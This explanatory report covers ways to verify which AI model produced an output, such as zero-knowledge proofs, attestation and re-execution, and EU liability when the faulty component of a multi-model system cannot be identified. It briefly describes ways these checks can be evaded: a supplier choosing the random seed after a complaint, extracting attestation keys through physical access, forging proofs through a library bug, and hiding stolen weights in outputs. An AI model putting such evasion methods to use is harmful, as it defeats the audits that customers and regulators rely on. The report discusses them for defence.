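| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, up to 16,000 tokens | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds, 4.4 to 7.9 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B), up to 1,024 tokens | About 110 tokens a second | 17 seconds, 18.8 MB |

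These systems ran different models on different hardware, so the table shows roughly what is possible but not which method is best. Spreading the work over several machines raised DeepProve's speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Proving each layer separately keeps the proof in *NANOZK* small and lets several machines work at once. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the 43 seconds covers only the feed-forward part of one layer, and about 6 seconds of it is proving. The measurements of complete layers stop at a width of 128, compared with 768 for the smallest GPT-2. A complete layer at width 768 would take an estimated 68 seconds, so GPT-2's 12 layers would take nearly 14 minutes one after another.

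*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making proofs easier to build. It divides a model into standard operations, each with its own proof method, so that developers can combine them for a new architecture. It reports that its proofs are smaller and take less computation to check than those of earlier systems.

Attestable, a start-up that launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding, wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible and that it had solved the problem. Its technical post, which noze quotes, is more cautious. There the company calls the results "alpha" and says that the system rounds all matrix multiplications to integers and limits the input and output together to 16,000 tokens, whereas Gemma 4 31B can normally handle 256,000. At launch, the company had not named its proof system or published anything that would let outsiders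 repeat the tests.

A supplier that rounds its multiplications is running a quantized version of the model, so a valid proof applies to that version. If the insurer's contract required the developer's original version, the supplier could be breaking the contract even with a valid proof for every letter.

Outsiders can check much more of FlashProve because Anthropic published the code and released a technical report with *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and the prover does work only for those. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prover also streams the weights from ordinary memory, so one graphics processor is enough. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers around 16 million requests. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源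 FlashProve 系统* that each proof contains about 2,000 runs of the sum-check.

Proving an output still takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress" and that neither it nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

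The checking software can also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that a valid FlashProve proof can be trusted and does not reveal the weights. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. This caution is sensible, since *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) describes a bug in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. Before the developers fixed the bug, a dishonest prover could have used it to forge one kind of mathematical check.

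### Proving only the disputed letters

If each of the insurer's million letters a year used FlashProve's full 1,024 tokens, proving all of them would take one processor about 107 days and produce nearly 19 terabytes of proofs. The text would take up about 4 gigabytes, at roughly four characters a token.

The supplier can avoid most of this work by proving a letter only after a complaint. FlashProve takes about a minute to prove a single request by itself. For this to work, the commitment to the weights must already exist, and somebody must have kept the exact input. The bigger obstacle for the burst pipe letter is length, because a typical policy is far longer than 1,024 tokens, though it might fit within Attestable's limit.

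The supplier must also have fixed the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. If the supplier could choose the seed after a complaint, it could search for one that made the named model produce the cheaper model's output. The search would be hopeless for a whole letter but easy for a component that answers only "pass" or "hold", like the insurer's checker. The insurer could prevent this by sending a seed with every request.

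### Sampled checks and re-execution

An investigator who will accept weaker evidence can use methods that need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes one in which the provider puts all the intermediate values of a run into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then picks a few random paths from the output back to the input, and the provider reveals only the values on those paths. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

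The method relies on different models producing clearly different intermediate values. Tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B supported this, and several obvious ways of faking the values failed. But a small sample can miss a substitution. If each check had a 10% chance of catching one, checking 50 letters would have a more than 99% chance of exposing a supplier that always used the wrong model, but checking only the burst pipe letter would probably miss it. Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for repeated audits and for providers who face penalties if caught.

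Another option is re-execution, in which a verifier with the same weights repeats the run and compares the results. This usually takes less computing time than the original run, because the verifier already has the finished letter and can process all its tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. The developer of a closed model would have to do this itself or trust an auditor with the weights.

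The verifier also needs the seed. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose re-execution to catch attackers who hide stolen weights in a model's answers. Many tokens could plausibly continue a sentence, but far fewer are plausible once the verifier knows the seed. This would also help the insurer, because a letter from a substitute model would contain tokens that the named model would not have chosen with that seed.

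### Why honest reruns can disagree

Re-execution is complicated because a computer can get different answers to the same calculation. Computers store most of a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 at both steps and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

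Graphics processors split large sums into parts and may combine them in a different order on different hardware. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out that even two runs on the same processor can give slightly different outputs. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

A verifier can allow for small differences, but the limit is hard to set. Honest suppliers fail if it is too strict, and a quantized model may pass if it is too loose, because quantization is a form of rounding.

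*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a workshop paper from June 2026, shows that the apparent randomness comes from rounding decisions that software can predict and reproduce exactly. A verifier could then simulate the supplier's processor and demand identical results, but would need to know which hardware and software the supplier had used. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem by prescribing the arithmetic, but the supplier then has to use the same arithmetic when it writes the letters.

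### Finding the first operation that differs

Two servers may claim to have run the same model on the same input and still return different outputs. In a dispute protocol, a referee compares their values halfway through the computation. If the values match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one operation remains, then carries out that operation to see which server was right. A computation with a trillion operations needs only about 40 comparisons. Anchuri and colleagues include a protocol of this kind.

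The referee only has to check whether two numbers are equal, whereas language models that searched agent traces by halves had to judge which half contained the mistake, and often judged wrongly. The protocol is reliable because every operation is exactly specified, unlike most of the agents' steps. But at least one of the two servers must be honest. Both must also round in exactly the same way, or the referee may find only a harmless rounding difference.

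### Hardware attestation

An attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software it is running. The processor keeps the program and its data in a protected area, calculates a fingerprint of the program, and signs it with a key built into the chip. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that a customer can check this attestation before sending a prompt, and that an auditor can compare it with the published source code. The fingerprint can identify the model only if it covers the weights as well as the program that runs them.

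Attestation slows a model down far less than a zero-knowledge proof because it doesn't require complex calculations for each token. Companies already use it, mainly to protect customers' privacy, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing a service that uses attestation.

The insurer would have to trust the chip's maker, the attested software and everyone with physical access to the server. Researchers have published attacks in which someone with such access connects a device between the processor and its memory and recovers the signing keys. An attacker with those keys can sign a false statement about the software. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 processor, which noze cites, excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the protection covers. This weakness is serious in a dispute about model substitution because the suspected supplier may own the server.

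Protected hardware doesn't secure the rest of a provider's service. In late 2026, a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. Miller says one of the three apparently ran models only in protected hardware. The case concerned leaked data, so it doesn't show that anybody forged an attestation.

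| Method | What the insurer relies on | Cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 to 94 times a normal run, for FlashProve | Short inputs and prescribed arithmetic |
| Sampled checks | Different models leaving different intermediate values | Milliseconds | Weak evidence about a single letter |
| Re-execution | A verifier who has the weights | Up to one extra run | Differences in rounding |
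| Dispute protocol | At least one of two servers being honest | A second full run and some comparisons | Differences in rounding |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the software and whoever can reach the server | Small | Physical attacks |

For the burst pipe letter, a zero-knowledge proof would be the strongest evidence if the supplier could produce one. Until proof systems can handle longer documents, the insurer would probably do better to require attestation for every letter and have an independent auditor rerun the model when a customer complains.

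### What a proof would settle about the letter

Suppose the insurer accuses the drafting model's supplier of using a cheaper model. The supplier sends a proof, and the insurer checks it against the developer's commitment, the input, the seed and the letter. If the proof is valid, the accusation was wrong, and the insurer can stop looking for a substitute model.

The proof also shows what input the model received, because the input is part of the statement being proved. The supplier can therefore show that the input included last year's policy, and the insurer can compare the input with the request it sent. The input also includes the supplier's standing instructions, so the supplier would have to reveal them or publish a commitment to them beforehand.

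A supplier that can't produce a proof may have swapped the model, lost the seed or run faulty software. In 2025, for example, a compiler fault at Anthropic sometimes made the sampler lose the most probable token, so the right model gave wrong answers. Anthropic could not have produced a proof that covered sampling for those answers. If it had been able to run such proofs, it could have identified the damaged answers one by one, which its own tests couldn't do.

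A valid proof does not show whether the letter was right. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) raises the objection that cryptography can only relate numbers to other numbers. The supplier could produce equally valid proofs for a letter based on the current policy and a letter based on last year's. To tell which letter was wrong, the insurer needs the rule from its contracts that the policy must cover the date of the damage.

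The proof also doesn't show that the input was sound. The retriever's supplier could use a system like OpenVM to prove that its program had searched a particular index and returned last year's policy. If the index contained the current policy, the investigator would look for a fault in the program. If it didn't, the investigator would ask whether the insurer had ever sent it. Separate components make the fault easier to trace, because each supplier can prove what its own component did and the insurer can check that each component's output matches the next one's input. With a monolithic model, a proof would confirm every multiplication between the customer's form and the letter, but the investigator couldn't identify any of them as the step that should have chosen the right policy.

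The proof also doesn't establish whether it was reasonable to use this model, and it might even weaken the insurer's position. If the developer had warned that the model often missed exclusions in long policies, a customer who relied on a wrong letter could use the proof to show that the insurer chose that model despite the warning.

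## European law when the faulty component cannot be identified

A court may have to decide who pays for an injury even when no investigator can say which component caused it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets the injured person claim against the company that assembled the product, which can then try to recover the money from its suppliers. Under the directive, the maker of a defective product is liable for the damage the product causes even if the maker wasn't negligent.

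### What the directive covers

The directive treats software, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, as a product. It covers death and injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Only individuals are entitled to compensation.

These rules do not cover the insurer's burst pipe letter, because a customer who paid for repairs expecting the refund promised in the letter has lost only money. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. It does not trigger liability by itself, according to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) in the signed text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The customer would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

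The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

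The product liability directive applies to products that companies first place on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps and five with no known public progress. Austria, one of the seven, has since consulted on a draft, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

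An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts would apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

### A robot with three suppliers

Suppose a company sells a home-care robot that helps people stand up. The company bought the robot's three models from different suppliers. A perception model estimates from camera images whether the user is steady, a planning model determines when to let go, and a movement model controls the arms. In 2027, the robot lets go of a woman before she has her balance, and she falls and breaks her hip. Her losses come to €90,000.

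The perception model may have classified her as steady when she was swaying. The planning model may have failed to account for a correct classification, or the movement model may have opened the arms when the plan was only to loosen them. The robot's log records when the arms opened but not what the models passed to one another.

Under the European Union's directive, the woman must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove which model failed. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

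She can also ask the court to order the robot's maker to disclose evidence, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understood form. According to the law's recitals, the evidence can include new documents that the maker has to compile from its records, so handing over a disk of raw sensor data might not be enough.

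The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- the maker fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered
- the robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage

Once the defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If the woman can show that the robot opened its arms while she was still rising, she can probably rely on the third situation, since a broken hip is a typical result of a fall.

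The maker might reply that she let go first. The log would then matter more, and withholding it would count against the maker. If the maker discloses everything and the experts still can't explain the fall, the woman can use another presumption. She has to show that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and that the robot was likely defective or the defect likely caused her injury. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Some countries may make this easier, since Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties".

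The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example with video showing that the woman pushed the arms away. Showing that two of the three models worked correctly would not help the maker, because she is claiming for a defect in the robot as a whole.

### Whom she can sue

The claimant can most easily sue the robot's maker because it is liable for the whole robot, including any defective component it built in. If the maker is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue the company that stored and shipped the robot. A shop becomes liable if none of these companies can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

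She can also sue the supplier of a model, but only if that model was defective and made the robot defective. If exactly one of the three models failed and the evidence points equally to each, the chance that any particular model was defective is one in three. She then can't use the presumption against any supplier if the court takes "likely" to mean more likely than not. But the robot was certainly defective on the same evidence, so her claim against its maker succeeds.

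A claimant who sues only the maker might be unable to obtain the suppliers' internal records, although she may not need them. The directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties in the case, and national law governs access to evidence held by anyone else.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so she can collect the full €90,000 from any one of them. A contract between the companies can't reduce what they owe her. If one company is bankrupt, the others bear the loss instead of her. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation under the jury's award.

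### How the dispute returns between suppliers

After paying the woman, the robot's maker can seek recourse, which means recovering the money from other companies liable for the same damage. A supplier is liable only if its own component was defective, so the maker, unlike the woman, needs evidence of which component was defective. The directive leaves the details of recourse to national law and does not say that the maker can use the presumptions that helped her.

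A supplier has a further defence if the robot became defective because of the maker's design or instructions. Suppose the perception model gives each judgement a confidence score, and the maker designed the robot to ignore the score. A report of "steady, 55% confident" might then be acceptable output from the model but dangerous in a robot that disregards the 55%. The table shows who would probably bear the loss after different findings. The woman could recover from the maker in every case.

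| What the investigation finds | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The perception model confidently reported that she was steady when she was swaying | The perception model's supplier |
| The planning model let go too early because it followed the maker's instructions | The robot's maker |
| Every model met its specification, but the maker combined them badly | The robot's maker |
| The planning model was defective, and its supplier is a small firm whose contract rules out recourse | The robot's maker |
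| The records do not show which model failed | The robot's maker, unless its contracts say otherwise |

The fourth row reflects a special rule for software. If a supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put its component on the market, it and the maker can agree that the maker will not seek recourse against it. The legislators wanted to support innovation by small software firms, and reasoned that the maker is liable for the whole product anyway.

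The maker's interests in the two disputes can also conflict. Evidence that the perception model failed would help the maker recover money from the supplier, but would also help the woman prove that the robot was defective. The maker therefore has a reason not to investigate too openly until her claim is settled, and by then some of the suppliers' records may be gone.

### What the AI Act's logs would show

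The EU's AI Act has separate record-keeping rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.

The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains. A care service that lent the robot to the woman would be a deployer, but she would not be one if she had bought it for herself, because the definition excludes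 personal use.

Six months is short compared with the time she has to sue. The directive gives her three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. She generally cannot sue more than ten years after the robot went on the market. A maker could delete the log after six months, possibly without breaking the AI Act, and have nothing to disclose when she sues a year later. It is unclear whether a court would presume a defect in that case, because the maker must disclose only evidence it still has.

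Article 25 covers the supply chain. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or gives an existing system a high-risk purpose becomes that system's provider. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment, says that this includes telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

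The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or other component, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment added AI models to the list by name and introduced fines for breaking this rule. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines.

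None of these duties clearly requires a record that would identify the faulty component. Article 12 requires the system's functioning to be traceable, but it lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. The robot's log of when its arms opened might satisfy Article 12 without showing the perception model's output.

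A robot that lifts frail people arguably needs more detailed records, because the required level of traceability depends on the system's purpose. Technical standards may eventually require them. Until then, the maker can't be sure that Article 25 entitles it to detailed records from its suppliers, since the written agreement only has to cover what the maker needs to comply with the Act.

The rules would come too late for the woman in any case, because the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay also weakens the product liability directive for now. Under its recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act's logging duty does not yet apply.

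The rules that apply in 2028 depend on the kind of product. If the robot is a medical device and counts as high-risk, the articles apply directly, although a model already on sale is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is machinery, which seems more likely, the amendment exempts it from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Those requirements must reflect Articles 12 and 19 but need not reflect Articles 25 and 26. The robot's maker could therefore have to keep logs while its suppliers have no matching duty to help.

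### Two older cases

Courts faced this problem long before AI. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with shoulder pain that later led to muscle paralysis. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. The California Supreme Court ruled that everyone who had been in charge of him could be called on to explain what had happened. At the retrial, those who had been present said they had seen nothing go wrong, but the judge found against them.

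In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet that could have come from either gun hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held that each hunter had to prove that the pellet was not his, and that both were liable for the full damage if neither could.

The cases differ in how fair the result was to the defendants. Both hunters had been careless, so the only uncertainty was whose carelessness had caused the injury. Some of the hospital staff had probably done nothing wrong, but the court put pressure on the staff because they knew what had happened and the patient did not.

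The robot's suppliers are more like the hospital staff. Two of them may have supplied good models, but together the suppliers have most of the evidence. The directive goes less far than *Ybarra*, because it puts the pressure on the robot's maker instead of making every supplier prove its innocence. The maker chose the suppliers and could have required better records from them. The directive's presumption against a defendant that withholds evidence serves much the same purpose as the ruling in *Ybarra*.

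### Why dividing the bill does not make everyone careful

If companies split the cost whenever nobody can identify the faulty component, they have too little reason to be careful. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982) that when only a team's joint result is visible, no rule that divides the whole result, and nothing more, among the members can give all of them the right incentive.

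Suppose two suppliers can each run a safety test that costs €60,000 a year and prevents injuries that would cost €100,000. Nobody else can see whether a supplier ran its test.

| Suppliers that test | Cost of testing | Cost of injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | €120,000 | €0 | €120,000 |
| One | €60,000 | €100,000 | €160,000 |
| Neither | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |

The total cost is lowest if both suppliers test. But if they split the cost of injuries equally, a supplier that skips its test saves €60,000 and pays only €50,000 more for injuries. This holds whatever the other supplier does, so both skip their tests and each pays €100,000.

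No other split would make both suppliers test. If the first supplier pays 70% of the cost, it will test, because skipping would cost it €70,000. The second will not test, because skipping would cost it only €30,000. For both to test, each must lose at least €60,000 when it skips testing and the other does not. These losses add up to €120,000, but the injury costs total only €100,000.

An equal split would work if the test cost only €40,000. Holmström's general result applies when each member can adjust its effort gradually. At the best level of care, spending one more euro prevents about one euro of injuries. A supplier that bears half the cost of injuries gains only 50 cents from that euro, so it stops spending before it reaches that level.

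One solution is to make the suppliers together pay more than the damage. If each had to pay the full €100,000 whenever only one test was missing, both would test. Together they would owe €200,000 for €100,000 of injuries, so someone outside the team would have to receive the extra €100,000. The robot's maker could write this into its contracts, but it would profit from injuries, and a court might refuse to enforce such a large penalty.

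The other solution is to find out who skipped the test. If a trace or an audit identified the supplier, that supplier could be made to pay the whole €100,000, and testing would be cheaper for both companies. Joint and several liability protects the injured woman, but it can't replace this evidence, because the companies together still pay no more than the damage she suffered.

### Is this fair to careful suppliers?

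The directive partly protects careful companies from paying for careless ones under joint liability, because a supplier whose component was not defective owes nothing. But a supplier can take great care and still deliver a defective model. If the planning model was also defective and its supplier has gone bankrupt, the perception model's supplier could have to pay the full €90,000, even if its own defect played a small part. The robot's maker is in a harder position, since it is liable for models it may have been unable to inspect. Reed and colleagues raised the same concern about placing the whole burden on one member of the chain.

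The usual reply is that the companies can correct this among themselves through recourse, contracts and insurance. The maker could choose its suppliers, check their finances and negotiate terms, while the injured woman had no say in who supplied the models. Reed Smith advises companies to review their contract terms on recourse and on access to the information they would need to defend a claim.

A contract between the maker and its suppliers could borrow from the directive. Each party would record what it receives and delivers, and a supplier that couldn't produce its record of a run would be presumed to be at fault. The contract could also fix each party's share of the loss in cases that remain unexplained. Fixed shares would give too little incentive for care, as in Holmström's argument, but the presumption would give every supplier a reason to keep records, which would make unexplained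 cases rarer.

This reply works best when the maker has enough bargaining power to get such terms. A small robot company that rents its planning model from a large AI developer will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract. The directive bans limits on what the developer owes the injured woman, but not on what it owes the robot company. Even if the robot company proved that the planning model was defective, it could recover only a fraction of the €90,000.
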